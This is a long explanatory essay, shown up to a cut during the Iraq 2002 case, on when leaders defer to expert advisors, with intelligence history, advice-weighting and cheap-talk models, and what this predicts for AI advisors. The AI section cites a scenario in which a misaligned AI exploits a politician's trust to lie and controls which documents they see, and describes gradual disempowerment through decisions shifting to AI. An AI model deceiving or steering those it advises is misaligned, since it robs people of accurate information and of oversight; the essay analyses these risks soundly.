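# When leaders defer to better analysis, and what that predicts for AI advisors

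## What does it mean for a leader to defer to an advisor?

Governments employ analysts who study foreign armies, economies and politics full time, and who often know more about a question than the president or minister who has to decide it. Some leaders follow the analysis, while others read it and decide against it. Writers on intelligence have argued since the 1940s about how analysts and leaders should work together, and psychologists have studied a smaller version of the problem by giving people advice in a laboratory and recording how far they move towards it. AI is now a new kind of advisor. By July 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were so close to the best human forecasters that the essayist Scott Alexander could not clearly rank them (*The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, 2026).

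A leader defers to an advisor when they adopt the advisor's judgment because it is the advisor's, and their own would have been different. In government that judgment is usually an estimate of what is true or likely, such as whether a neighbour will invade or how long a regime will last, rather than a recommendation about what to do. A leader can fully accept an estimate and still refuse the course of action that seems to follow from it, so a refusal to act is weak evidence that the leader ignored the advisor.

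### Analysts and the people they write for

In the United States, the most formal product of this work is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), the intelligence agencies' joint judgment on a question. It is written by the National Intelligence Officers, whom *Estimating the estimators* (2026) describes as senior experts who condense the views of many agencies into one document. Together they make up the National Intelligence Council, which sits under the Director of National Intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Director of National Intelligence (DNI)*. In its *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), the director's office (ODNI) lists policymakers, "warfighters" and domestic law enforcement as its readers and promises them intelligence that is "independent, and unvarnished".

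The case for that independence comes largely from Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who served in wartime intelligence, published *Strategic Intelligence for American World Policy* in 1949 and later ran the CIA's Office of National Estimates for fifteen years. Kent wanted analysts to supply knowledge of the outside world and policymakers to decide policy. Analysts would "stand behind them with the book open at the right page" (quoted in Davis, *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949*) and would compare courses of action on request without choosing one. He wanted this separation because analysts who work for a policy office drift towards its line. He thought good administration could fix the other problems of working too closely with policymakers, such as trivial assignments and falling research standards, but he saw no remedy for this drift. But analysts who never meet policymakers do not know what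 to work on, and Kent thought too much distance a greater danger than too little. His compromise was to keep analysts and policymakers in separate organisations that stayed in constant contact.

Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who had briefly run a branch of the CIA's early research office, reviewed Kent's book in 1949 and thought that Kent had misunderstood the job. Kendall complained that analysts treated the future as "a tape all printed up inside a machine" that they only had to read out. Leaders want to know what they can change. Kendall therefore thought a useful estimate would identify which factors will decide whether General de Gaulle takes power, and how outsiders could affect them, rather than just predict that he will take power in six months. Such an estimate is harder to score afterwards, because the leader's own action becomes one of the causes of the result.

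People still disagree about whether intelligence analysts should be kept separate from policymakers. Gomez (2023), in *Intelligence and Policymaking*, argues that seven decades of separation built a strong ethic of objectivity but made analysis steadily less relevant to policy. Gomez would place analysts inside policy offices, and points out that separation doesn't stop a policymaker from distorting a conclusion once the analysis is finished.

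An organisation chart does not guarantee separation either. In 2025 a National Intelligence Council report cast doubt on links that the White House had drawn between a Venezuelan gang and the Venezuelan government. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that the acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, pushed for changes to the report, and that new layers of review followed. Critics feared politicization, which means bending analysis, or the public use of it, to fit a policy already chosen. Leaders also cannot defer to estimates they never receive. *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) cites eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter, who said that intelligence sharing across the government and with Congress had slowed and at times stopped.

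### Deference and three things that resemble it

Suppose rebels are advancing on a foreign capital and a president has to decide whether to evacuate the embassy. Analysts put the chance that the city falls within a month at 80 percent, and the president orders people out. The president could have arrived at that order in several quite different ways, though an outsider who saw only the estimate and the order would conclude that the president listened to the analysts.

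Suppose a president thinks a city has a 20 percent chance of falling because she has met the commander of its garrison and trusts him. Her analysts put the chance at 80 percent. She defers to them if she still can't find the flaw in her own reasoning but adopts their estimate and acts on it because they have followed the war for years. If the analysts had instead shown her photographs of the garrison leaving, and she had drawn the conclusion herself, their advice would have influenced her without her deferring to anyone. The distinction is less clear in real cases, since a leader often has to take the evidence on trust as well.

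Or the president may already have agreed with the estimate, because a neighbouring prime minister had telephoned the night before and convinced her that the city was lost. The estimate then changed nothing, and her agreement doesn't show what she would have done if the analysts had disagreed with her. Kent came to regard such agreement as a hazard. In lecture notes from the early 1970s, reproduced in Davis's *Sherman Kent's Final Thoughts on Analyst-Policymaker Relations*, he called an estimate that coincides with its readers' own view a "Siamese twin" and warned that neither side then takes proper account of new evidence against the shared view.

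Partial influence differs from deference in how the president reaches her decision, though news reports of the two would look much the same. Suppose she raises her own probability from 20 percent to 40, sends the families home and keeps the diplomats in place. The estimate has changed her decision, but she is still relying mostly on her own judgment.

A leader can also use an estimate as cover for a decision she has already made. The president decided two weeks ago to close the embassy because of a quarrel with the host government, and at a press conference she cites the estimate as a more respectable reason. If the analysts had put the chance at 5 percent, she would still have closed the embassy and cited something else.

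These histories differ in what the president would have done with a different estimate, or with none, which nobody can observe. An observer can also make the opposite error and miss deference because no visible action followed. A president might fully accept the 80 percent estimate and still keep the embassy open, fearing that an evacuation would hasten the collapse. In his notes on warning, Kent held that a warning is complete only when the policymaker hears it, believes it and acts, though acting may mean no more than calling colleagues together to discuss the threat. An outsider generally sees only the action and has to guess whether the policymaker believed the warning.

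### The weight of advice

Psychologists get around the problem by recording the first opinion before the advice arrives. In the standard set-up, which Schultze and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, describe, a person makes an estimate, receives an advisor's estimate, and then makes a final one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advisor that the person travels:

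weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives an example in which someone first answers 150, hears an advisor say 163, and settles on 155. The person has moved 5 of the 13 units toward the advisor's answer, so the weight of advice is 5 ÷ 13, or about 0.38. The final answer is therefore a weighted average, with about 38 percent of the weight on the advisor's answer and 62 percent on the person's own. A weight of advice of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely.

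But an average weight can be misleading about how many people deferred. In Himmelstein and Budescu's two-stage model, people first decline the advice, adopt it whole, or compromise, and only those who compromise then choose a weight in between. An average weight of 0.3 could therefore come from ten people who each moved 30 percent of the way, or from three who adopted the advice outright and seven who ignored it. Only those three fully deferred. The formula is also undefined when the advisor and the person start from the same number, because it divides by the distance between them, which is zero.

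This works in a laboratory because the experimenter controls what happens between the two answers. The question has a numerical answer, the first estimate is on record, and the advice is the only new thing the person learns. Almost none of this is true in a cabinet room. Leaders seldom write down a probability before a briefing. Their final answer is a decision, which also reflects budgets, allies and elections, and other advisors have usually spoken in the meantime. Even the "first" estimate is seldom free of the analysts' influence. Kent observed that intelligence collectors, proud of their best items, pass them to policymakers before analysts have evaluated them, and so turn their readers into "junior grade intelligence officers". The leader may have been absorbing pieces of the formal estimate for weeks before it arrives. Diaries and transcripts sometimes let a historian reconstruct an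 earlier view, but a leader who writes a memoir has obvious reasons to remember that view selectively.

### Right or wrong, followed or rejected

Whether a leader follows advice is a separate matter from whether the advice was any good. Crossing the two gives four combinations.

| | Leader follows the advice | Leader rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right** | The leader benefits from the analysts' knowledge, often with nothing much to see | A sound warning goes to waste |
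| **Advice wrong** | The leader shares the analysts' mistake | The leader escapes the mistake, by judgment or by luck |

The leader must choose a column without knowing the row. Later readers know the row, or think they do, but outcomes can mislead them. Kent took "probable" to mean odds of about three to one. If analysts use the word accurately, about one in four of the events they call probable will not happen, so a single failure does not show that they reasoned badly. Successful action can also make good advice look wrong. If the president in the example had sent weapons to the garrison and the city had held, the 80 percent estimate would have looked like a false alarm.

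Hindsight makes these judgments worse. In September 1962 the US intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union would probably not place offensive missiles in Cuba. It did, and the one senior doubter, CIA director John McCone, has looked prescient ever since. Kent (1964) explained how the estimators had missed the deployment in *A Crucial Estimate Relived*, and discussed it again in the later lecture notes. Kent recalled that there was no evidence of offensive weapons at the time, so the estimators reasoned from past Soviet practice, which had been to keep such weapons at home and to avoid confrontations where the United States was stronger. If McCone had taken his intuition to President Kennedy, Kent argued, the rest of the intelligence community and the government's four leading Soviet experts would have opposed him. Kent ran the office that drafted the estimate and so had an interest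 in defending it, but he was right to focus on what a sensible reader could have believed in September, before the October photographs showed the missiles.

The other trap is in the choice of cases to study. In the foreword to the CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration* (2014), Peter Clement, a former manager of CIA analysis, recalls the events that prompted calls for reform: the attacks of September 11, the 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, the 2007 estimate on Iran's nuclear programme, the fall of the Shah, and India's nuclear tests of 1998. Each was a failure or a public quarrel. Commissions don't investigate cases where a minister read an accurate report and acted sensibly. Ignored false alarms also go unrecorded, and there are probably many of them, since Kent thought that fear of missing something important drives analysts to warn too often.

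An invented example shows how much this can distort the apparent rate of rejection. Say that leaders receive 1,000 estimates, follow 900 and reject 100. Disaster comes after 20 of the rejections and 10 of the acceptances. Historians who write only about the disasters will find that leaders rejected the advice in two-thirds of their 30 cases, even though leaders rejected only one in ten estimates overall. Case histories can still show how a leader came to trust or dismiss an estimate, but they are poor evidence of how often leaders do either.

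### Two predictions about AI advisors

One prediction about AI is that leaders will filter its advice as they have filtered human advice, taking what suits them and discounting the rest. Alexander argues that governments already pursue policies no honest expert supports, so there is no reason to expect one more expert to change anything just because it is an AI. Alexander also reports that two AI forecasting systems put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI, enforced by checks on data centres, at 1 percent and 2.2 percent. Alexander's own political allies had put money and effort into such a treaty, and Alexander concluded that the question lay outside what the systems are good at. That may well be correct, but people find it hard to notice their own filtering because their reasons for discounting advice are sometimes sound.

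The rival prediction is that AI advice will become good and convenient enough that leaders stop filtering it. Rushing (2026), in *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive*, imagines a busy politician who dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill, watched the state spend $40 million on emergency repairs, and now gives way when the AI objects. The trust comes from a run of visible successes, and it deepens because the same system summarises the politician's documents and helps decide which ones the politician sees. Rushing fears an AI that exploits this trust to lie, but an honest one would gain the same influence. Alexander allows for a slower version, in which years of good calls by AI restore a public habit of relying on expert judgment.

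A commenter on Rushing's essay expected AI systems to have about the same role as today's technical advisors, who are influential and often slanted but not in charge. Rushing replied that the essay was about much stronger systems, ones that match or beat the best humans at making decisions. The commenter then agreed that leaders would be strongly tempted to defer on every question of strategy, because of the AI's competence rather than its persuasiveness. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the advisor's advantage becomes and how much leaders lose by deciding without it.

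The two predictions differ when a leader initially disagrees with the AI on something that matters to the leader. If filtering persists, the weight of advice on such questions will stay low, however good the AI's record, and leaders will keep quoting the AI when it agrees with them. If filtering ends, leaders will move most or all of the way to the AI's answer. A leader might also ask the AI before forming a view, in which case the formula can't be applied because there is no first estimate. If this became a habit across a government, it could lead to gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over society through many small transfers of work and decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover.

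## When would it be rational to defer?

A leader who moves only a third of the way towards her analysts' estimate may be stubborn, or she may have given it the weight it deserved. To tell which, we need a standard for how far she should have moved. Statistics provides one for advisors who are honest but fallible. Economists have worked out another for advisors whose goals differ from the leader's, and by that standard she often has good reason to discount their advice.

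### Weighting by accuracy

Suppose the president in the earlier example wants to know how many days the garrison can hold the city. She thinks 70 and her analysts think 40. Neither leans high or low on average, but her estimates of this kind typically miss by 20 days and theirs by 10. (The typical miss here is the standard deviation, and its square is the variance.) If the two sets of errors are independent, the most accurate weighted average gives the analysts this weight:

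analysts' weight = leader's error variance ÷ (leader's error variance + analysts' error variance)

The analysts' estimate gets a weight of 400 ÷ (400 + 100), or 0.8, so she should move 24 of the 30 days towards it and settle on 46. Including her estimate helps slightly even though her errors are twice as large. Full deference would be only a small mistake, because the weighted average typically misses by about 9 days and the analysts alone by about 10.

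Now suppose she suspects the analysts of slanting their estimate but doesn't know which way. They may want the embassy closed, or they may be reluctant to admit an army they helped train is collapsing. If she knew they were understating the figure by 20 days, she could add them back and lose nothing. But a slant of unknown direction works like extra error. If its standard deviation is 20 days, the analysts' variance rises from 100 to 500, their weight falls to 400 ÷ 900, or about 0.44, and she should settle on about 57 days, even though they know as much about the garrison as before. Once that standard deviation passes about 17 days, she should trust her own guess more than theirs. Doubt about an advisor's goals can therefore outweigh a large advantage in accuracy.

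The errors may also overlap, because the president and the analysts have read some of the same cables. Writing L and A for the typical errors of the leader and the analysts, and r for the correlation between their errors, the best weight on the analysts becomes:

analysts' weight = (L² − rLA) ÷ (L² + A² − 2rLA)

Leaving the slant aside, a correlation of 0.25 between the president's error and the analysts' raises the analysts' weight from 0.8 to about 0.88, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1. The correlation would be 0.5 if the analysts already had all the president's information, including the opinion of the garrison commander she trusts, and she had merely added some noise. Her estimate would then contain no information that theirs lacks, so she should defer completely. At a correlation of 0.8 the weight is 1.33, which would take her past the analysts' 40 days to 30. This odd result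 arises because her error is then mostly a magnified copy of theirs, so the direction in which she differs from them is some evidence of the direction in which they are wrong. Few leaders could know the correlation well enough to act on this.

### Rougher grounds for trust

No president has these numbers, and people usually rely on rougher evidence to decide whom to trust. A good record helps if it is on the same kind of question, since an analyst who predicts elections well may know little about sieges. It also helps if the advisor works in a field that exposes mistakes. A layperson can accept a mathematician's surprising claim about mathematics without following the proof, because other mathematicians would have caught an error, while philosophers and sociologists have no comparable test. A leader may also have argued with the advisor many times and found that the arguments she could check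 were sound, which gives her some reason to accept conclusions she can't check.

General ability is weaker evidence for deferring. An honest advisor who is much cleverer than the leader probably deserves a good deal of deference, but a few centuries ago many of the cleverest people were superstitious and would have passed on their superstitions with their advice. Widespread deference also makes advisors' errors overlap. If nine advisors have adopted a tenth's view without saying so, the president has only one independent estimate, even though all ten agree.

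Most of this evidence helps in judging the size of an advisor's errors but is little help in detecting slant. A record of past estimates can eventually expose a consistent slant, but it takes many forecasts to establish even how accurate an advisor is. An advisor can also be accurate for years on questions where they have no stake in the answer, then slant their answer to one where they do.

### What an advisor with different goals can say

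The accuracy formula treats slant as a kind of noise, but an advisor with an agenda chooses what to say with the leader's reaction in mind, and the leader knows it. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) analysed this situation and found that the better-informed party divides the possible truths into ranges and reports only which range the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such solutions exist, repaired it, and confirmed the theorem. One can check the simplest case by hand.

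Suppose a general knows what share of an emergency fund the city's defence requires. The president knows only that it lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. She wants to spend exactly the required share, while the general wants her to spend that share plus b, where b measures the difference in their goals. Each one's loss is the square of the gap between the share she spends and the share that person wants. Economists call this "cheap talk" because the general can say anything without a direct penalty and the president can't verify it.

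Suppose b is 0.1 and she takes the general's reports literally. When the city needed 40 percent of the fund, he would say 50. She would learn to subtract 10 points, he would start adding 20, and soon his figures would carry no information. A vague report can remain informative, because to exaggerate he would have to claim a much higher range, which may make her spend more than he wants. He can credibly say "less than 30 percent" or "more than 30 percent", and she responds by spending the middle of the range, 15 or 65 percent. If the city needs 29 percent, he would like 39, which is slightly closer to 15 than to 65, so he truthfully says "less". If the city needs 31 percent, he would like 41, which is closer to 65, so he truthfully says "more".

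The same reasoning gives the general rule. At the boundary between two neighbouring ranges, the general must be indifferent between the two reports, so his preferred spending (the boundary plus b) has to lie exactly halfway between the midpoints of the ranges. That makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest range has length l, then N ranges have a total length of Nl + 2N(N−1)b, which has to equal 1. Since l must be greater than zero, the general can send N distinguishable messages only if

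2N(N−1)b < 1

When b is 0.01, the general can send the president seven different messages, and when b is 0.1, he can send two. When b is 0.25 or more, he can send only one, so he can tell her nothing. His reports of high need are always the vaguest, because those are the ones he is tempted to make falsely. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) shows that in this case both sides would prefer the version with more messages, so the general also loses when the president can't quite believe him.

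Jain and Roy add that the difference in goals can change with the news. In their example, a spending agency wants a larger budget than the treasury, especially when the economy looks strong. An optimistic public forecast therefore makes the agency's account of its needs less credible, even though the forecast contains nothing about those needs. A finance minister who trusts the agency in a recession and doubts it in a boom may be consistent.

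In laboratory experiments, people with a stake in the answer convey less as goals diverge, but often more than the theory predicts. Language models exceed the theory's predictions by much more. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) put eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in the general's position and told each one the truth, its own b and the payoff rule. On a scale from 0 (the messages carry no information) to 1 (they reveal everything), the models averaged between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on b, while the theory allows between 0.18 and 0.53. These averages exclude one model that often broke the required format. The models mostly stated the truth plus b, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

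That strategy would be best against a listener who takes every number literally. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, worked out what an advisor does when some listeners are like that and others correct for the bias. The advisor exaggerates by more than b. If b is 0.1 and half of the listeners are literal-minded, the advisor adds 0.2. The sophisticated half subtract it and learn the exact truth, while the literal half overspend by 20 points. A president advised by one of these models could also recover the exact truth if she knew b. But the experimenters had written b into the instructions, and a real president would have to discover it.

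### Asking and delegating

The president could also hand the general the fund and let him decide. He would then spend b too much every time, at a cost of b², but he would use everything he knows. The economist Wouter Dessein showed that when the two parties' goals are close enough, delegating beats asking under fairly general assumptions. Ottaviani works through the simple case described above. When the president asks, her average squared error comes from the width of the ranges:

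cost of asking = 1 ÷ (12N²) + b²(N²−1) ÷ 3

For b = 0.1 and N = 2, this gives 0.0208 + 0.01, or about 0.031. Adding the losses from the two ranges gives the same result, since a range of length l contributes l³ ÷ 12, and (0.3³ + 0.7³) ÷ 12 is also about 0.031. Delegating gives a loss of 0.010, while ignoring the general and always spending half of the fund gives a loss of 1 ÷ 12, or 0.083.

| Difference in goals (b) | Messages possible | Cost of asking | Cost of delegating | Cost of delegating with a ceiling |
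|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.27 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

In this case the president does better to delegate than to ask whenever she could learn anything from the general's advice. At b = 0.27 she can learn nothing from what he says, but she still does better to let him choose than to choose without him. This advantage ends at b = 1 ÷ (2√3), or about 0.289. At b = 0.3 her loss is 0.090 if she delegates and 0.083 if she ignores him. If those are her only options, it is then rational for her to ignore him, even though he knows the answer exactly and she knows nothing.

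The last column of the table shows a better option, in which the president lets the general choose any amount up to a ceiling of 1 − b. This stops him overspending where the need is greatest. At b = 0.3 it reduces the loss to 0.054, well below the loss from ignoring him. But she has to know b to set the ceiling, and she has to keep to the arrangement. If b is 0.1 and the general chooses 50 percent, she can work out that the city needs 40 and will want to overrule him. If he expects that, he will go back to speaking in vague categories. Delegation therefore works only if a leader can commit to it in advance, and heads of government can usually reverse a decision.

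Two changes to the assumptions weaken the case for delegating. In one, Ottaviani lets the advisor's slant be b upwards or b downwards with equal probability, so the president can't correct for it. The advisor then has no reason to exaggerate, and the president can follow most recommendations exactly and adjust only the extreme ones. Asking for advice now does as well as delegating within limits, and better than handing over the whole decision. In the garrison example, a slant of unknown direction cut the analysts' weight almost in half because the president had her own estimate to fall back on, which she lacks here.

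The other change lets the expert decide what to find out. *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2016) argues that an expert who will make the decision gathers information only for their own purposes, while one who has to persuade someone else also learns about what that person cares about. A general who controls the fund may never look into what the president would have wanted to know.

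### Choosing whom to listen to

Leaders often choose advisors who share their leanings. In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that this can be rational even for someone who cares only about making the right decision, and even if biased advice is no easier to get than neutral advice. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the argument to foreign policy, arguing that an unexpected recommendation from a biased advisor can make a leader recognize a danger that a neutral advisor would not have made clear.

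In an invented example, a president is 80 percent sure that an intervention will succeed, and will go ahead if the odds are better than even. A neutral advisor objects to 75 percent of bad plans and 25 percent of good ones. If he objects, her confidence falls only to 57 percent and she goes ahead anyway, so she gains nothing by asking him. A hawkish advisor sees equally good evidence but needs stronger evidence against a plan before he objects, so he objects to 38 percent of bad plans and 5 percent of good ones. If he objects, her confidence falls to about 34 percent and she cancels. Consulting him raises her share of right decisions from 80 to about 84 percent.

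The example works only if advisors answer just yes or no. If the neutral advisor could lay out all the evidence, and the president had time to absorb it, she would learn at least as much from him as from the hawk. But presidents often get only a recommendation, and outsiders can't tell a leader who picks like-minded advisors for this reason from one who wants yes-men.

Letterie and Swank (1997), in *Learning and signalling by advisor selection*, reached a similar conclusion by modelling the advisor as a strategic player. A policymaker is considering a project whose value to her is p plus an unknown amount, equally likely to be anything between −t and t. Her advisor knows that amount, values the project at a plus the same amount, and recommends it whenever its value to him is positive. She does best with an advisor whose a equals her p, because he recommends exactly the projects she would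 choose with full information. If p is 2 and t is 10, she should still listen to an advisor who is mildly hostile to the project. But if a is below −6, he objects to so many projects she would like that she should go ahead whatever he says, even though he is better informed.

The choice is harder when the better-informed advisor has different goals from the leader. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) compares such an expert with a loyal advisor who knows less. The leader has some information of her own and can consult either advisor or both, at a cost for each. Even when she can afford both, she may not want both, because adding the loyal advisor can make the expert lie.

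The leader can trust the expert's report only when lying would backfire on him. Suppose that every person's information is equally good and consists of a single yes-or-no signal about a number between 0 and 1. If the leader consults only the expert, a false report moves her decision by a quarter. An expert whose goals differ from hers by less than an eighth would overshoot the decision he wants by lying, so he tells the truth. If she also has a report from the loyal advisor, the expert's lie moves her decision by only a fifth, and he stays honest only if the difference in goals is below a tenth. An expert with a difference of 0.11 therefore tells the truth when she consults only him, but lies when she also consults the loyal advisor. As the difference grows, the leader should first stop consulting the loyal advisor to keep the expert honest. If it grows further, she should consult the loyal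 advisor instead of the expert.

Migrow and colleagues use this to explain why new leaders often dismiss experienced officials. An official close enough to the last president to be trusted may be too far from the next one, even if he is no less competent. When the new leader is unsure where an official stands, evidence that he is closer to her than she feared can justify consulting him alongside her own people. Sherman Kent's wish to keep analysts away from policy fits the same logic, since analysts with no stake in the decision have less reason to slant their reports.

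People who know which side a source is on can also react in ways that look perverse. Voters sometimes think better of a favoured candidate after hearing something bad about them, and researchers have read this as motivated reasoning. Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013), in *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, describe scenarios in which a rational voter would do this too. A plausible reason is that an opponent with a serious scandal to reveal would have revealed it, so a weak attack is mildly good news. A leader who grows more confident after hearing a rival department's objections could be reasoning this way or fooling herself.

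### Blame and political cost

These models measure only the distance between the decision and the best decision, but a president also has to answer for the result. If she follows her analysts and they are wrong, she can share the blame, though voters may ask why she gave away a decision they elected her to make. If she overrules them and is wrong, an inquiry will find the estimate she rejected. She may defer more or less than accuracy warrants, depending on which outcome she fears more. At b = 0.1, giving the general control of the fund reduces her loss by about 0.021 compared with asking him for advice. If giving up control would do her more political harm than that, asking is the better choice.

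She may also need an advisor to convince other people. When a sceptical parliament has to approve the project in Letterie and Swank's model, a recommendation from someone who shares the policymaker's enthusiasm may not persuade enough members. With p at 2 and t at 10, it persuades only members whose leaning is −4 or higher. To win over more hostile members, she has to choose an advisor closer to them, so a leader may pass over the advisor whose advice best suits her own decision because she needs the votes.

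The calculation also leaves out power. Migrow and colleagues quote Max Weber on rulers who wanted to use experts' knowledge "without having to abdicate in their favor", and note that the leader in their own model faces no threat to her position. Dictators do face such threats, and Migrow and colleagues cite work by Egorov and Sonin in which a competent advisor makes a regime more stable but is also more dangerous if he turns against it, so rulers of fragile regimes tend to pass over more competent advisors for loyal people who know less.

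## When have leaders followed or rejected expert estimates?

Stalin in 1941 is the best-known example of a ruler whose experts were afraid of him. In the other five cases here, elected leaders weighed estimates from intelligence services that had much less reason to fear them. All six cases concern war or the use of force.

### Stalin and the German invasion, 1941

In the spring of 1941 Germany moved most of its army to the Soviet border, and Soviet agents reported it. Richard Sorge, a German journalist in Tokyo who spied for Moscow and had the German ambassador's trust, sent several warnings in May and June. Harro Schulze-Boysen, an officer in Germany's air ministry, reported in mid-June that preparations were complete and the attack could come at any time. Winston Churchill had also sent a warning in April.

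On 20 March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of Soviet military intelligence, summarised reports of a coming German attack, some of which were accurate. But his formal assessment concluded that Germany would most likely attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it, and that talk of war that spring was disinformation from British or perhaps German intelligence. Stalin already held this view, and his secret police had shot several of Golikov's predecessors.

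Stalin had signed a pact with Hitler in 1939 and did not believe Germany would start a second war while it was still fighting Britain. If Hitler did turn east, Stalin expected an ultimatum first, with demands for grain, oil or territory. He also suspected that Britain wanted to drag him into the war, so Churchill's warning made him more suspicious. The Red Army was still reorganising, and he badly wanted another year to prepare.

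When Stalin received Schulze-Boysen's report, he wrote an obscenity on it and called him a "disinformer". He took some precautions, calling up about 800,000 reservists under the pretence of training and moving several armies west. But he refused to put the border troops on full alert until late on 21 June, and even then he told them not to respond to provocations. Many units never received the order. Germany and its allies attacked a few hours later with more than three million men and had taken about three million prisoners by the end of the year.

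Historians disagree about how clear the warnings of a German invasion were. David Murphy, a former CIA officer, argued in *What Stalin Knew* (2005) that Soviet intelligence had done its job and Stalin rejected its findings. Gabriel Gorodetsky, in *Grand Delusion* (1999), found the reports more ambiguous and Stalin's caution more rational. Several warnings gave dates that passed without an attack. German officers spread stories that the troops on the Soviet border were there to mislead Britain or to press Moscow for concessions, and until June even Britain's intelligence chiefs thought Germany was more likely to demand concessions than to invade.

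Stalin had reasonable grounds for doubt in April. They were much weaker by mid-June, when an alert would have done little harm if the warnings were false. Stalin disagreed, because he feared that visible preparations would provoke the attack. He rejected his agents' warnings, but the most senior expert agreed with him, so this is not quite a case of a leader rejecting his experts.

### Johnson and Vietnam, 1964 to 1968

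When Lyndon Johnson became president in November 1963, the most recent major estimate on South Vietnam had misled his predecessor. Harold Ford's *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, a CIA history by an officer who had drafted many of the Vietnam estimates, describes how this happened. The analysts' draft of February 1963 described "very great weaknesses" in the South Vietnamese war effort. CIA director John McCone sent it back as too pessimistic and told the drafters to consult senior policymakers. The April version found that "the situation is improving", and McCone told President Kennedy the estimate had indicated that the United States could win. Within weeks the situation had become much worse.

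During 1964 the analysts gave Johnson's administration two kinds of judgment, which it treated very differently. The first was about how badly the war was going. In February a special estimate gave South Vietnam "at best an even chance" of withstanding the insurgency over the following weeks or months. McCone repeated the message in person. Johnson's advisors believed it, and Ford credits these reports with contributing to the March decision to prepare for attacks on North Vietnam.

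The other judgment was about whether such attacks would work. Walt Rostow, a State Department official, argued that bombing the North would save the South. In March, an interagency group's intelligence subcommittee concluded that it would not. In April the Joint Chiefs of Staff tested the idea in a war game, in which the North responded to American escalation by sending more troops into the South. The American side had to choose between a much larger war and a humiliating retreat. A second game in September, played by several of the government's most senior officials, also ended in stalemate. The officer playing the president sent Marines to Vietnam on 26 February 1965 in the game's calendar, and Johnson actually sent them on 8 March.

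In November 1964 a panel of intelligence officers concluded that bombing North Vietnam would probably not persuade its leaders to reduce their support for the insurgents. The panel reasoned that those leaders had begun the war assuming American willpower would gradually wear down. It also noted that most North Vietnamese lived in villages that supplied most of their own needs, so destroying the country's few industries would not change daily life much.

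The administration had already committed itself in March, when it adopted as formal policy the "domino" thesis that the loss of South Vietnam would probably bring all of Southeast Asia under Communist dominance or influence. It asked the CIA's Board of National Estimates about the thesis only some weeks later. The board replied in June that Cambodia might fall quickly but the rest of East Asia probably would not, and Ford finds no sign that the reply had any effect. Johnson also worried about voters. He told McNamara, his defence secretary, in May that he did not want a war, but that people were coming to think he had a no-win policy.

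Johnson may never have heard the panel's argument. When he met his principal advisors on 19 November, none of them mentioned the intelligence officers' doubts, and the working group's final report two days later left the dissent out. He had his own doubts about bombing, and in December he cabled his ambassador that he had "never felt that this war will be won from the air". But he concluded that he needed more soldiers on the ground. After insurgents killed eight Americans at Pleiku in February 1965, he began sustained bombing and then sent the Marines. North Vietnam matched the escalation. The American force eventually exceeded half a million, and South Vietnam fell in 1975.

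The CIA had no clear position on Vietnam for Johnson to reject. Its director, John McCone, agreed with his analysts that the South was failing, but by May 1964 he wanted to bomb the North hard and thought air power might be decisive. In September he told Johnson that losing Vietnam would mean losing Southeast Asia, which his own Board of National Estimates had denied. The formal estimates were also inconsistent. In one from October 1964, analysts judged that North Vietnam would probably suspend its attacks for a time if the bombing increased gradually. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, correctly expecting more attacks instead.

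The analysts' alternative was also unattractive. Most of them thought the war had to be won in the South by a better South Vietnamese government, and successive coups had shown how hard it was to get one. A president could accept that bombing would probably fail and still prefer it to a defeat he thought certain. Ford's history also needs some caution because he took part in the first war game and sent McCone a critique of it. He acknowledges this problem and describes the analysts' errors as well as their successes.

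In 1967, political pressure led to an estimate of enemy strength in Vietnam that was well below the true total. The Communists' Tet Offensive in early 1968 then forced the administration to re-examine its policy, and this time a CIA officer, George Carver, had real influence. Carver, the director's special assistant for Vietnam, had usually been more optimistic than his colleagues until shortly after the offensive.

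### Iraq, 2002 and 2003

The Bush administration received two sets of judgments about Iraq within four months. Many of the same agencies contributed to both, as did Paul Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the region. The administration publicised the first, which was wrong, and set aside the second, which was largely right.

In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, US intelligence agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. They thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on the nuclear programme. The main evidence for a revived programme was Iraq's purchase of aluminium tubes. The Energy Department's experts doubted that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but the department still joined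 the majority. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quotes a senior intelligence officer's view that the department's position had "made sense politically but not substantively".

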